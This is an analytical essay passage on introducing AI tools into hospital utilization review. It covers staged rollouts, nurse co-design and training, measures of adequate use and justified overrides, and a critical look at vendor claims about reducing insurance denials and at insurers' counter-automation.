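Nurses may ignore an accurate tool or accept its output without reading it. The silent trial can't reveal either problem, so the hospital has to introduce the tool in stages. It observes how staff work now, designs the new routine with the nurses and physician advisors who will use it, pilots it on one unit or with one insurer, trains each role, expands the rollout, and reviews the results.

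### What nurses say about using AI

*Nurses' Experiences Using AI in Clinical Practice* (Scott, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of nurses who had used AI at work. In 17 of the studies, nurses described benefits such as earlier detection of sick patients or faster documentation. Sixteen covered practical conditions, and nurses often said they would use AI only with training, enough time, and software that worked with the hospital's existing records. They liked clear screens and tools that fitted their own tasks. They were put off by slow responses, records that were hard to edit, output that ignored the patient's context, and worries about privacy.

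The review offers useful guidance for a rollout, but it may not describe utilization review nurses well, because it excluded research on administrative settings and nurses were the majority of participants in only nine of the studies. Its search ended in September 2023, so it covers very little work on large language models. It also collects nurses' own reports, which don't show whether they used the tools correctly. Scott and colleagues recommend involving nurses in design but acknowledge that direct evidence on co-design is sparse.

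### Observe the present work

Someone who doesn't manage the nurses should sit with them for several shifts, including a weekend, and write down each step of a review. The notes should cover where nurses look for the physician's plan, how often they have to call, and which insurers make them retype the same facts on a website. The observer should also follow a few cases to the physician advisor and record how long each case waits.

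The hospital then has to decide whether to change anyone's job before it adds software. In a case study by Iodine Software (2025), case managers at an academic health system also handled utilization reviews and struggled with competing priorities. An AI summary may shorten each review, but a case manager still has to decide whether to start the morning with reviews or discharges.

If the observer's notes match the procedure manual exactly, this stage has probably failed, because real work involves shortcuts and workarounds that the nurses may have hidden.

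Observation should continue once staff have the tool. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya, tested software that reviewed clinicians' notes during a visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that Penda's staff shadowed clinicians at every clinic and found that the feedback often arrived too late. The software slowed down when many people used it at once, which earlier testing hadn't revealed. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine. Engineers fixed the slowdown, but the late notes required coaching and a change in how those clinicians worked.

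### Design the routine with its users

A hospital that buys a finished product usually can't change the model, but its staff can still influence where the summary appears, when an alert interrupts them, what a nurse must confirm and which override reasons the screen lists.

The closest documented example to utilization review is a prior authorization assistant for expensive drugs, which the Duke Institute for Health Innovation built with Duke's revenue management staff. The assistant compares the patient's chart with the insurer's criteria. If the patient meets them all, it drafts a cover letter and lists the records to send. Otherwise it displays a message to stop and shows which criteria the patient didn't meet. In tests on 83 past cases, it got the authorization status right every time and made 7 errors on 970 individual criteria. These results probably overstate the tool's accuracy, because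 the team adjusted the prompt or data after an error and then reran the same case.

Clinicians can also catch errors that engineers would miss. When Duke's hospital physicians tested an AI discharge summary, they noticed that the model sometimes misread written dose instructions and added up the doses incorrectly. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the output looked plausible and only reviewers who knew the documentation conventions could spot the mistake. Duke then told the model to copy medication information word for word and not to calculate doses. A utilization review nurse might similarly notice that a summary counts time in the waiting room toward the two midnights.

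Simulated cases are an easy way to start. At UCLA Health, a focus group of nurses tried a chart-summary tool on realistic patient scenarios before a small pilot. The errors such groups find are more informative than their ratings. Becker's Hospital Review's *How HCA and Google built a nurse-approved AI tool* reports that nurses at one hospital rated a shift-handoff tool 86% accurate and 90% helpful, but these figures are the nurses' opinions, not measured error rates. One nurse in Iodine's case study said the chart summary read almost as if a doctor had dictated it, which is praise for its style but little evidence of its accuracy.

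At this stage the hospital has to decide how much power the design group has. I would let the group delay the pilot until the vendor or the hospital fixes a specific fault the group has identified. If the same complaint comes up at three meetings and nothing changes, the group has no real influence, and the nurses will soon stop coming.

Hospitals often leave nurses out of decisions about AI. Patricia McGaffigan of the Institute for Healthcare Improvement has informally surveyed hundreds of nurses at her talks, and she says in Healthcare Innovation's *Why It Is Crucial to Involve Nurses in AI Development Processes* (2025) that very few had played any meaningful part in decisions about generative AI. Duke's chief nursing executive says in Becker's Hospital Review's *Inside Duke's human-centered tech transformation* that the people closest to the work, including nurses, help design its technology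 from the beginning. Yet when Duke opened its chart-search tool, Scout, to the whole health system in July 2026, the rollout didn't include registered nurses.

The 148 nurses who already had access to Scout averaged 36 tasks each, compared with 28 for attending physicians. In about 43% of their tasks, the nurses asked for a judgment or calculation, a category that includes checking whether a patient meets criteria. These nurses were probably enthusiasts, but their use suggests that a tool built mainly around physicians' requests could fail to meet review nurses' needs.

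### Pilot it on one unit or with one insurer

Piloting the tool on one unit is usually better than piloting it with one insurer, unless the tool depends heavily on that insurer's criteria. On one unit, a few nurses can use the same routine all day, though the hospital will see few cases from each insurer. A pilot with one insurer lets nurses learn a single set of rules, but they have to switch between two routines in the same shift. Duke started its drug assistant with one drug and one team in January 2026, added a second drug with other teams in February, and planned to add more in May.

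The pilot should include some nurses and physicians who didn't volunteer, because volunteers may be unusually comfortable with new software. It should also run long enough to cover weekends and at least one insurer's busy period.

Unopened summaries are a sign of trouble, and so is a nurse keeping her own spreadsheet alongside the new worklist. The hospital should ask what the spreadsheet contains before telling her to stop. If it lists each insurer's deadline, the worklist probably needs a deadline column. Yeh and colleagues found a similar workaround when a hospital restricted who could write prompts, which led clinicians to develop them in personal documents that the hospital couldn't oversee.

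### Define adequate use before measuring the effect

If denials don't change during the pilot, the tool may not work, or the nurses may hardly have used it. The hospital can tell which only if it decides beforehand how much use counts as a fair test.

*A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers set a minimum level of use for an AI tool at UW Health in Wisconsin before a randomized trial. The tool drafts clinic notes from recorded conversations, so the results concern note-writing, not utilization management. Twenty clinicians used it for about three and a half months, and the median clinician completed 65.4% of eligible notes with it. The researchers set the minimum at 48%, which they describe as three standard deviations below the mean. They used this threshold to allocate licenses and to check that clinicians were using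 the tool as intended.

The 48% threshold shows what is unusually low for this group, not how much use brings a benefit. The calculation is also puzzling because the middle half of the use rates ranged from 50.6% to 84.0%, so three ordinary standard deviations below the mean would be close to zero. The standard deviation probably describes variation in the group's average. If so, 48% isn't an extreme result for an individual clinician.

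Interviews with 10 of the 20 clinicians helped explain why some used the software more than others. Some patients refused to be recorded, for example, and the software suited some clinics and tasks better than others. Staff contacted clinicians who used it little and offered them personal mentoring. In utilization management, an interview might reveal that a nurse skips the summary because one insurer accepts only its own form. She wouldn't need more training, and the hospital should stop counting those cases as eligible.

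For a criteria-matching tool, adequate use could mean that the nurse opens the output, checks at least one source passage, and records her own answer. The hospital might require this in 70% of eligible cases during the second month, before anyone looks at the denials. When it compares results, it should include the cases of nurses who rarely used the tool, because dropping them would leave only the nurses and patients the tool suited best.

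### Train each role, then coach

Duke required staff to complete a course of about 11 minutes before they could use Scout. That may be enough to teach them how to operate the tool, but it is very short for learning to recognize a misleading summary. Longer courses don't guarantee this either, since physicians in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of AI training and wrong advice still misled them. Mello and colleagues found that some administrative staff at Stanford understood generative AI poorly, so the training should also include staff who make no clinical decisions.

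Staff should practice on the cases they will actually handle.

| Role | What to practice | Sign that training has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Utilization review nurse | Ten old charts, some with a wrong date or a missing plan in the summary | She accepts output without opening any source notes |
| Physician advisor | Judging a disputed case from the chart, then looking for evidence the briefing omits | The insurer's doctor can't find a fact the advisor cites |
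| Treating physician | Answering a request for a missing plan, and knowing that a criteria match isn't an admission order | The physician pastes in checklist wording that doesn't describe the patient |
| Appeals staff | Checking dates, codes, claim numbers and quotations | The same error appears in several letters |
| Manager | Reading the override log alongside the blinded audit | Only nurses who disagree have to explain themselves |

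One practice chart could be that of the woman with chest pain. A nurse passes if she notices that the chart has no plan for the night and calls the physician, even if the software marks the criteria as met.

*Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use* (Tănase, Mureșan and colleagues, 2026), a Romanian study, examined whether training and legal knowledge were associated with correct use of an AI tool. The study covered 87 nurses at a hospital where AI warns staff that a patient may be deteriorating. Auditors checked 10 of each nurse's responses against five parts of the hospital's procedure.

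| Requirement | Nurses who met it |
|---|---|
| Record that a person verified the output | 85.1% |
| Record the tool and its version | 75.9% |
| Note that the patient was told about the AI, where required | 80.5% |
| Report implausible output | 73.6% |
| Send no patient data to an unapproved AI tool | 93.1% |

Only 44 nurses (50.6%) met the strict standard of fulfilling every requirement each time it applied, though 76% of individual responses were fully correct. Among nurses who had taken a course of at least four hours on AI rules and data protection, 70.3% met the standard, compared with 36.0% of the others. The trained nurses also had more formal education. When the researchers weighted the groups to make them more alike, the difference in meeting the standard was no longer statistically significant.

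Scores on a 24-question test of legal knowledge were more strongly linked to correct use. Each additional 10 points out of 100 was associated with about five times the odds of meeting the whole standard (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 13.1). But the nurses took the test after the audited work, and the test and the audit drew on the same rules, so careful nurses may simply do well on both. The study supports testing what staff remember, but it doesn't prove that teaching them the rules changes their behavior. A nurse's written statement that she checked the output also doesn't show how well she checked it.

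The study also shows that self-reports can make a documentation problem look much worse than it is. Only 40% of the nurses said on the questionnaire that they routinely recorded having told the patient about the AI, but among those with at least one case that required such a note, 78.5% had written it every time.

Six nurses failed the data requirement. Four had uploaded patient data to unapproved generative AI sites, and the other two had written notes that contained output from an unapproved tool. Appeals staff may also be tempted to use unapproved tools if the official one is slow or writes poor letters, so their training should explicitly cover the use of such tools.

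Penda's experience suggests that training also needs follow-up. In the first month, clinicians had training but little active encouragement to use the software. They made 6.4% fewer diagnostic errors and 4.3% fewer treatment errors than colleagues who couldn't see its advice, but neither difference was statistically significant. Penda then chose a respected colleague at each clinic to champion the software, and added weekly coaching and individual feedback. Over the next seven weeks, the reductions were 16.0% and 12.7%. Coaching may explain much of the improvement, but Penda had also made the software faster, and the clinicians had had more practice. OpenAI, whose model Penda used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

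### Expand in steps and review

The hospital has to decide what evidence justifies adding the next unit. Duke requires more evidence for the prompts that Scout's users save and share as more people use them. An individual can use a prompt without further evidence if they check each answer. Before about five people share it, it has to succeed more than 85% of the time on accuracy, completeness and relevance, in at least five patients. Before about 20 people share it, local staff must evaluate at least 30 runs. Use by everyone eligible requires central approval and continuing checks. Only two of 752 saved prompts had reached that level by August 2026.

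It is sensible to require more evidence as the number of users grows, but five patients are very few. A prompt that fails in one case out of five on average would still pass a five-patient test about a third of the time. Yeh and colleagues say that nobody has independently validated the thresholds. A utilization management tool that has passed a local test of 300 cases has much stronger evidence behind it, though a new unit may record its plans differently. A sudden rise in "can't tell" answers or help desk calls is a good reason to stop expanding.

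Adoption figures are easy to misread while a tool is being rolled out. Four weeks after Scout's system-wide launch, 77.9% of the clinicians who had finished its course had used the tool, but they were only about a quarter of the 8,306 eligible account holders, because most hadn't taken the course. Among earlier users, 59.8% were active in the month after they started and 45.9% in the sixth month. This decline isn't necessarily a failure, because a physician may need chart search only occasionally. A similar decline among review nurses who work through the same list every day would be much more worrying.

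The first full review could take place after three months and the next after six, with the nurses and physician advisors present. They decide whether to keep the routine, change it or recommend withdrawal to the committee.

### Count justified overrides as well as logins

Clinicians can use a tool often and still use it poorly. At UW Health, the accuracy of diagnosis coding fell from 79% to 35% after a change to the note template removed the list of the visit's diagnoses. Use of the AI fell by only about 7 percentage points around the same time, and that could have been chance. A dashboard that tracked only use would not have shown the problem. Accuracy recovered after the hospital restored the list and retrained the clinicians.

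A good rollout should increase both logins and justified overrides. Suppose the software is wrong in 6% of cases. This table compares the first month with two possible results six months later.

| | Outputs opened | Wrong outputs | Justified overrides | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 500 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Month six, good rollout | 900 | 54 | 43 | 11 |
| Month six, poor rollout | 900 | 54 | 10 | 44 |

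The login figures for the two later months are identical, but nurses in the poor rollout accept four times as many errors. An override is justified if a reviewer who reads the chart without seeing the software's answer agrees with the nurse. The hospital should also count unjustified overrides, since a nurse who rejects everything would catch every error. If a new version of the software makes fewer mistakes, the number of justified overrides should fall, so the share of errors that nurses catch is a better long-term measure than that number.

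Penda tracked how many visits ended with a red alert still in place and told clinicians how they ranked against their peers. Its staff had first reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound. Even so, a clinician could clear an alert either by improving the patient's care or just by writing what the software checked for. A hospital that ranked review nurses this way would risk automation bias, with nurses accepting the tool's answers without checking them. This may show up in the logs as answers confirmed within seconds, with no source passage opened.

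### Jobs, monitoring and loss of skill

Some nurses fear that hospitals want AI to replace them. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of American Nurses Enterprise, says in Southwick (2026), *Nurses need a seat at the table in using AI*, that the technology can't substitute for human care. This is an opinion unsupported by employment figures, and it fits bedside nursing better than work done mostly from charts. In ICD10monitor's *How AI is Reshaping Case Management*, a board member of the case managers' association writes that AI doesn't replace clinical judgment, but she suggests that software could screen low-risk patients so that staff needn't fully assess every patient at admission. That would reduce the hours the current work takes.

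A nurse has little reason to help improve the tool if she expects her suggestions to lead to a colleague losing their job. The hospital should therefore say before the pilot what it will do with any time saved. It might promise not to cut review nurses' jobs for a year and to use the time for full reviews of incomplete charts. If it plans to leave vacancies unfilled, it should say that too.

The worry about surveillance is well founded because most of these projects logged what individual staff did. Goettl adds that nurses ask what happens to them legally if they disagree with a recommendation. A fair rule would let nurses and their coaches see individual results while managers see only totals for the unit, with exceptions for suspected privacy breaches and falsified records. The Romanian hospital gave the six nurses who broke the data rule extra training and didn't discipline them. Unit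 totals offer no privacy in a very small department. Xsolis' *Citizens Medical Center Reduces Denial Rates by 12%*, for example, refers to a single utilization review nurse at that hospital, who works with editable AI summaries. In such a hospital, the nurse and her manager need to agree in writing how the hospital may use the logs.

Loss of skill is harder to assess. Researchers at the Institute for Healthcare Improvement recommend that nurses stay able to work without the technology in case it fails, but they offer no measurements of how quickly skills decline. A hospital can collect its own measurements with little extra work. If ten nurses share the monthly audit of 100 charts, each reviews ten without the software, and the physician advisors can check whether their accuracy changes over the year. New nurses have no earlier skill to fall back on, so they should learn to review a chart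 by hand before they get access to the tool.

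## Whether denials fall

Vendors report that their software reduces denials, sometimes by more than half, but no controlled study has tested this. Mello and colleagues knew of none in January 2026, and the results vendors have published since then lack comparison groups. Oke and colleagues tested Stanford's discharge alert in a randomized trial, but the alert used a fixed rule, and the trial measured patients' status, not denials.

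### Five measures that are easy to confuse

Reports of success use several different measures, and an improvement in one is weak evidence about the others. HFMA's *Claim Integrity Task Force*, a report from the professional association for hospital finance staff, gives formulas for initial denials, overturns and write-offs. The table adds the usual definitions of final denials and the observation rate.

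| Measure | Calculation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Initial denial rate | Claims refused at first ÷ claims submitted | Whether the insurer pays later |
| Final denial rate | Claims still refused after any appeals ÷ claims submitted | The cost of the appeals |
| Overturn rate | Denials reversed and paid ÷ denials resolved | How many denials there were |
| Write-offs | Denied dollars the hospital gives up ÷ its net patient revenue | Recent denials still in dispute |
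| Observation rate | Observation patients ÷ observation patients and inpatients | Whether each status was right |

The HFMA calculates initial denials both by number of claims and by list charges, so one refused heart operation can raise the charge-based figure more than several refused one-night stays. Its formulas cover only claims that the hospital submits after discharge. If an insurer refuses inpatient status and the physician advisor gets that reversed by telephone before the hospital submits the claim, the case never becomes a denied claim.

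The HFMA calculates the overturn rate as a share of all denials, while KFF calculates it as a share of appealed denials. If insurers deny 100 claims and the hospital appeals 40 and wins 30, the rate is 30% by the HFMA's formula and 75% by KFF's.

Some reversals are partial. If an insurer refuses an inpatient stay and then agrees to pay for observation, the hospital can count the denial as overturned even though it may receive only about a third of the inpatient payment. The HFMA has a separate formula for these cases, and a hospital should ask for the resulting rate whenever a vendor quotes an overturn rate.

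Initial denials can far outnumber final ones. *Insurance denial rates increased in 2025* reports figures from Kodiak Solutions, which sells financial software to hospitals. In 2025, insurers initially denied 21% of commercial inpatient claims from Kodiak's clients but finally denied only 3%.

### How one measure improves while another worsens

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 stays that it could bill as either inpatient care or observation. It bills 800 as inpatient, and insurers initially deny 120 of those. The example compares this situation with three changes the hospital might make.

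| | Now | Bill doubtful stays as observation | Send missing documents sooner | Bill more stays as inpatient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation rate | 20% | 26% | 20% | 14% |
| Inpatient claims | 800 | 740 | 800 | 860 |
| Initial denial rate | 15% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Overturn rate, all denials | 50% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Final denial rate | 7.5% | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Inpatient stays paid | 740 | 703 | 744 | 774 |

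Billing doubtful stays as observation produces the lowest final denial rate and the fewest paid inpatient stays. Optum warns that case managers who have learned an insurer's habits may keep a patient in outpatient status because they expect a denial. An Xsolis director describes the same practice in *From Reactive to Proactive*, a sponsored article in Becker's Hospital Review. Both companies sell a remedy, but the problem is plausible, because a nurse whose manager watches only the denial rate can lower it by classifying doubtful stays as observation.

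Sending documents sooner mostly prevents denials that the hospital would have overturned anyway. The initial denial rate falls by a third, but the hospital gains only four paid stays. It also has 40 fewer denials to handle, which may be the larger benefit. The overturn rate falls from 50% to 30%, which would look like a failure on its own.

Billing more stays as inpatient raises both denial rates and brings in the most money. It is an improvement only if the additional 60 patients qualified for inpatient care, and the table does not show whether they did. In a white paper, the physician advisors' society, ACPA (2025), advises health systems to find an acceptable balance between inpatient revenue and final denials. It also says that hospitals differ too much for a single national target for the observation rate.

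### Results that vendors and hospitals report

Most of the published results come from customers of Xsolis. The company reports Summit Healthcare's figure in *How AI Utilization Review Is Reshaping the Mid-Revenue Cycle* (2026) and Beacon Health System's figures in *Scaling Physician Advisor Success*. In the table, "missing" marks information not given in the published accounts of the result.

| Customer | Reported result | Period | Missing |
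|---|---|---|---|
| Summit Healthcare | Initial medical necessity denials down 60% | Not given | Baseline, number of cases, comparison group |
| Citizens Medical Center | Denial rate down 12% | After a pilot that began in May 2025 | Baseline, comparison group |
| Beacon Health System | 78% peer-to-peer overturn rate; 5,118 reviews | 2025 | Earlier rate, number of calls, comparison group |
| Doylestown Health | Observation rate "improved" by 20%, conversions to inpatient by 37% | First six months of use | Baselines, comparison group |
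| Yale New Haven Health | Observation discharges down from 16.69% to 12.75% | Before and after adoption | Dates, comparison group |
| Inova Health System | Observation rate "right-sized" | Not given | Any figure |

Summit's claim of a 60% fall in denials is the most impressive, but it has the least information behind it. The fall could be from 500 denials to 200 or from 5 to 2. The figure covers only denials over medical necessity, so the hospital's total denial rate must have fallen by less unless other denials fell just as sharply.

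Xsolis attributes the 12% fall in denials at Citizens to its AI-written summaries, but doesn't specify whether the fall is relative or in percentage points. If insurers had been denying 15% of claims, a relative fall of 12% would bring the rate to 13.2%, while a fall of 12 percentage points would bring it to 3%. The hospital also reports that insurers now respond in 12 hours instead of 24. Clearer summaries could plausibly have this effect, but this figure also comes from the customer.

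Beacon's 78% overturn rate is a good result for the calls its physicians made, but it doesn't measure how many denials they prevented. The 5,118 reviews include more than peer-to-peer calls, so multiplying the two figures wouldn't give that number. Beacon also uses the software to pick the cases most worth pursuing, which raises the overturn rate whether or not it raises the number of reversals. For example, if insurers refuse 100 stays, a physician who calls about all of them and wins 50 has a 50% overturn rate, while one who calls about only the 50 strongest cases and wins 39 has a 78% rate but 11 fewer paid stays.

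Doylestown's figures come from hospital officials Mace interviewed in 2022. "Improved" presumably means fewer patients stayed under observation and more moved from observation to inpatient status. The officials also reported a return of 7.3 times the hospital's investment after three years, up from 4.6 times at first, but Mace doesn't explain which costs and revenues they counted.

The Yale study is the best of these because it gives both rates and was peer-reviewed. Tuccio and colleagues, who studied their own health system, published it in the *Journal of Doctoral Nursing Practice* in September 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review. About 39 fewer patients per 1,000 were discharged under observation status. Xsolis' *Peer-Reviewed Proof* quotes the paper's conclusion that the tool "effectively reduced observation service discharge rates". A before-and-after comparison can't establish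 that the tool caused the drop, because other things may have changed too. The result also doesn't show whether denials fell, and Yale's denial rate could have risen if insurers refused some of the additional inpatient claims.

Competing vendors publish even less. CorroHealth's *Utilization Management*, a product page, advertises a 50% decrease in observation rates and a 23% increase in the average payment per medical case, but doesn't identify the hospital, the period or the baseline.

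R1's Phare product is too new to have much of a record. Pennic reported in September 2026 that the Guthrie Clinic, a health system in Pennsylvania and New York, was among the first to deploy it. The article does not report a fall in denials there.

### Other reasons for a fall

After a hospital buys software, its denials can fall for unrelated reasons. Several of the Xsolis customers made other changes that could explain their results.

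Citizens also has a new agreement with a large national insurer to use Precision UM, Xsolis's arrangement for classifying high-scoring stays automatically. That could reduce denials even if nobody read the AI summaries. Xsolis doesn't say when the arrangement began, so it may or may not have affected the 12%.

Added staff and better routines could also explain the improvement. Beacon buys physician advisor services from Xsolis along with the software. It had also moved its reviews from an outside company back to its own staff, and a merger later doubled its physician advisor's work. Xsolis itself writes that the health systems with the strongest results standardized their reviews and clarified who was responsible for each step before they started using the AI, so the new routine might have produced much of the improvement on its own.

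The rules for insurers also changed in January 2024, when Medicare Advantage plans had to start following the two-midnight rule. ACPA reports that observation rates in these plans have since moved closer to those in traditional Medicare, although the plans don't fully comply. A hospital that compared 2023 with 2024 would therefore probably have seen its observation rate fall even without any software.

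Another rule for 2026 limits the plans' ability to reopen inpatient stays they have already approved. ACPA suggests that plans might respond by approving fewer stays while patients are still in the hospital and deciding after the hospital sends its bill. That would lead to fewer peer-to-peer calls and more denied claims, even if hospitals worked as before.

The mix of patients also affects the observation rate. According to ACPA, admissions for pneumonia and heart failure peak in winter, so hospitals should compare a six-month result with the same six months of an earlier year. Moving simple operations to a separate surgery center can also lower the hospital's observation rate, because those patients no longer count toward it. A change in the formula can make the rate appear to improve too. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are under observation and a new report adds 150 newborns, who are always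 inpatients. The rate falls from 20% to 17.4% although nobody's status has changed.

Vendors also choose which results to publish. *Beyond the AI Arms Race* (Brink, 2026) reports that Xsolis's network links more than 600 hospitals with insurers. Suppose the software had no effect and the hospitals' denial rates just varied from year to year, with about two thirds of hospitals ending up within 20% of where they started. By chance, about 14 of the 600 would see a fall of at least 40%, and the odds would be slightly better than even that at least one would see a fall of 60%. I don't know how much these rates really vary, but a company with hundreds of customers can expect a few to have excellent results by chance.

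Regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by a more ordinary one, makes this worse. Hospitals are most likely to buy denial software after a bad year. If insurers usually deny 10% of a hospital's claims but denied 13% in the year before the purchase, a return to 10% would look like a 23% reduction.

### The national trend

Some of these influences push denials up, so a before-and-after comparison can also make good software look useless. Kodiak Solutions' *Healthcare Provider Organizations Saw Net Revenue Losses From Final Denials* covers more than 2,300 hospitals. Their median final denial rate rose from 2.5% in 2024 to 2.7% in 2025, and insurers reversed slightly fewer initial denials. A hospital whose rate stayed the same did slightly better than the trend during that period.

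Medicare Advantage plans had denial rates more than double those of traditional Medicare. If more of a hospital's patients join these plans, its overall denial rate will probably rise even if it handles each type of insurance as well as before. The hospital should therefore compare results within each type.

Kodiak's headline figure, a 25% rise in hospitals' lost revenue, is easily confused with the change in the denial rate. Lost revenue includes bills that patients didn't pay. The final denial rate rose by 8% in relative terms.

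Clinical denials, which cover medical necessity and missing authorizations, accounted for nearly all of the rise but are still a minority of denials. The average initial denial rate was 11.6% in 2025, according to TechTarget, and the clinical rate was 2.6%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Despite better cash flow, providers missed out on more revenue in 2025*. If software prevented 60% of an average hospital's clinical denials, its initial denial rate would fall only to about 10%. Most nonclinical denials have causes, such as a duplicate claim or the wrong billing information, that a better judgment of inpatient status can't fix.

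### What a comparison group adds

Suppose a hospital has 5,000 stays a year, and insurers initially deny 10% of them in the year before it adopts the software and 8% in the year after. Denials fall from 500 to 400, so the vendor can truthfully report a 20% reduction.

Now suppose that similar units without the software went from 10% to 9% over the same period. The hospital can estimate the software's effect by subtracting the change in the comparison group from its own:

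effect = (8% − 10%) − (9% − 10%) = −1 percentage point

One percent of 5,000 stays is 50. The hospital would probably have had 450 denials without the software, so it can attribute 50 avoided denials to the software rather than 100.

The gain in final payment is smaller still. If the hospital would eventually have reversed 60% of those 50 denials, it would have been paid for 30 of the stays anyway, and the software secured payment for the other 20. The true number may be lower, because software that supplies missing documents prevents the denials that are easiest to reverse. If the hospital would have reversed 80% of them, the software secured payment for only 10 stays.

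The estimated return depends heavily on the method. If the insurer would otherwise have paid for observation, the 20 stays are worth about $3,400 each, or $68,000 in total, at the average Medicare payments Oke and colleagues quote. A vendor that claimed all 100 avoided denials and valued each at the full inpatient payment of $5,142 would report more than $514,000. The $68,000 leaves out the cost the hospital saves by not having to contest denials it would have reversed.

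Even this estimate may be due to chance. If the comparison group also has 5,000 stays a year, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 130 avoided denials to 30 additional ones. With 20,000 stays a year in each group, the interval for the same one-point effect would be about 0.2 to 1.8 points, which would suggest that denials really fell. A single hospital may need to run the comparison for several years or pool its data with other hospitals.

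A staged rollout provides a comparison group with little extra effort, because units that start later can be compared with those that start first. Choosing the order at random is better than letting the most eager unit begin. The hospital should check that denial rates in the two groups moved together before the rollout, and it should compare patients with the same insurers in the same months. It also has to wait for claims to settle. Three months after launch, many denials will still be under appeal, and the final denial rate will look too low if the hospital counts only those already closed as lost.

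The same comparison should include the observation rate and a blinded audit of patients' status. Otherwise the hospital could credit the software with avoiding 50 denials when nurses had billed 50 more stays as observation.

### How insurers respond

Insurers can automate too, and most of the evidence on what happens when they do comes from people in the industry. In January 2026, the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which evaluates health technology, brought together leaders from health systems, insurers, technology companies, investment firms and federal agencies. PHTI's *Administrative AI* (2026) reports that they agreed AI may reduce what one organization spends on each prior authorization but has not reduced costs for the health care system as a whole.

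Several participants described "bot wars", in which automated messages from each side multiply the exchanges over a single request. "Bots don't get tired of asking questions," said a healthcare provider, who complained that the review queue kept growing.

Extra rounds could cancel the savings. In the report, each round of a prior authorization request costs the insurer an estimated $40 to $50 and the provider $20 to $30, or $60 to $80 together. If AI halved those costs, a request that went from one round to three would cost $90 to $120, not including the price of the software. That is more than before, even though both sides could report that they had halved their cost per round.

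PHTI also separates clerical problems from clinical disagreements. When a request meets the criteria but lacks a document, software can find what is missing and the insurer can approve the request quickly. Exchanging documents faster may not settle a dispute about whether the patient needs the care, and many disputes over inpatient status are of this kind. An insurer may have every note about the woman with chest pain and still argue that she could have gone home on Sunday.

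Participants reported a similar escalation in billing. Visits are billed at higher levels after providers adopt AI scribes, and some insurers have responded by automatically lowering the level on claims that look unusual. PHTI warns that such cuts can hurt non-adopters, which tend to be smaller, rural or independent providers.

These findings usefully describe what insiders see, but PHTI didn't measure the number of exchanges or compare organizations with and without AI. Axios' *Future of Health Care* (2026) presents the workshop as evidence that AI is making matters worse, though PHTI's director, Caroline Pearson, told Axios that good 2025 data on the rise in billing weren't yet available. A spokesperson for AHIP, the insurers' trade group, replied that health plans use AI responsibly to improve care and reduce costs.

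Hospital groups report the same pressure. A January 2026 article in HFMA's *Denials Management* describes a "battle of the bots" in which some initial denials arrive within seconds of submission. A denial that fast may come from an automatic check for a missing code rather than a judgment about the patient. AHA's *Breaking the Claims Denials Cycle* (2025), which CorroHealth sponsored, says insurers' AI reviews have contributed to a sharp increase in rejected claims. Kodiak's data show a small rise for 2025 but can't show how much of it AI caused.

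PHTI cites estimates that prior authorization reduces medical and drug spending by as much as 5%, which can benefit people who pay premiums. If hospital software simply gets more requests approved, some patients will receive care they need sooner, but some of the extra spending will go to care that insurers had good reason to refuse.

### Whether one hospital's gain lasts

If software at the hospital with 5,000 stays prevents 50 denials a year, and the insurer's software finds grounds for 50 more, the total number of denials doesn't change. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why neither side is likely to stop using its software. If only one side stopped, the total would shift by 50 in the other side's favor.

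| Initial denials a year | Insurer doesn't automate | Insurer automates |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital doesn't automate | 500 | 550 |
| Hospital automates | 450 | 500 |

Automation by the hospital prevents 50 denials, and automation by the insurer adds 50, regardless of what the other side does. When both automate, the hospital is back at 500 denials and both are paying for software. If the hospital then cancelled its contract, denials would rise to 550, so the software is worth buying even though the hospital is no better off than before either side had it.

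How closely actual results follow this pattern depends on the source of the gain. If a hospital starts recording the physician's plan for the night, its chart is better and an insurer would have to find a different objection. This benefit should last longest for claims that plainly meet the rules. Gains from sending three times as many appeals are easier to counter, because the insurer can automate its replies or ask for more documents. Gains from predicting an insurer's habits may be the shortest-lived, since the insurer can change them.

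Insurers spend money processing denials and appeals, which gives them some reason not to issue denials they will probably reverse. But hospitals leave many denials uncontested, so an insurer can still profit from issuing weak ones. Software that makes appeals cheap enough to file against every weak denial would reduce that profit. This is the best argument that automation by hospitals could lower denials permanently, though no study has tested it.

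The comparison between units can't detect the insurer's response. If an insurer reacts to the hospital's appeals by reviewing all of its claims more strictly, denials rise in units with and without the software, and the difference between them stays the same. The software still appears to prevent 50 denials even though the hospital's total goes back up to 500. The hospital therefore needs to track its total final denials and dispute costs for each insurer, and compare both with other hospitals' figures.

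Savings from lower administrative costs may not reach patients either. Suhas Gondi, a physician executive who has written on AI and administrative waste, told Axios that efficiencies inside one organization generally increase its profit unless competition forces prices down. In a July episode of KFF's *The Business of Health with Chip Kahn* (2026), Pearson discussed whether the contest lowers national spending or only moves faster. The program's introduction calls this an open question.

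### Software that hospitals and insurers share

Both sides could instead use the same software during the stay. It would calculate a score from the hospital's chart that the insurer can also see, and the two would agree in advance which scores need no further review. Staff would then review the remaining stays. The insurer has no reason to deny a claim for a missing document if it already has the records, and the hospital can predict the decision if it knows the cutoff.

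Brink argues at length that shared data would let both sides see where insurers reverse their decisions on appeal, and fix the cause. He directs insurer partnerships at Xsolis, which sells one of the shared platforms. Becker's Hospital Review's *Collaborative AI* supports the same idea by quoting the company's chief operating officer and citing a white paper from AHIP, the insurers' trade group. The main advocates are therefore a company that sells the software and a trade group whose members would use it. They may be right, but neither presents a controlled comparison.

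*AI as Administrative Infrastructure* (2026) argues more broadly that AI could improve cost, access and quality together by reducing the friction between insurers and providers, so that less money goes to paperwork. The paper combines published estimates of waste with reports from early users. It makes a reasonable case that the savings are possible but does not show that they have occurred.

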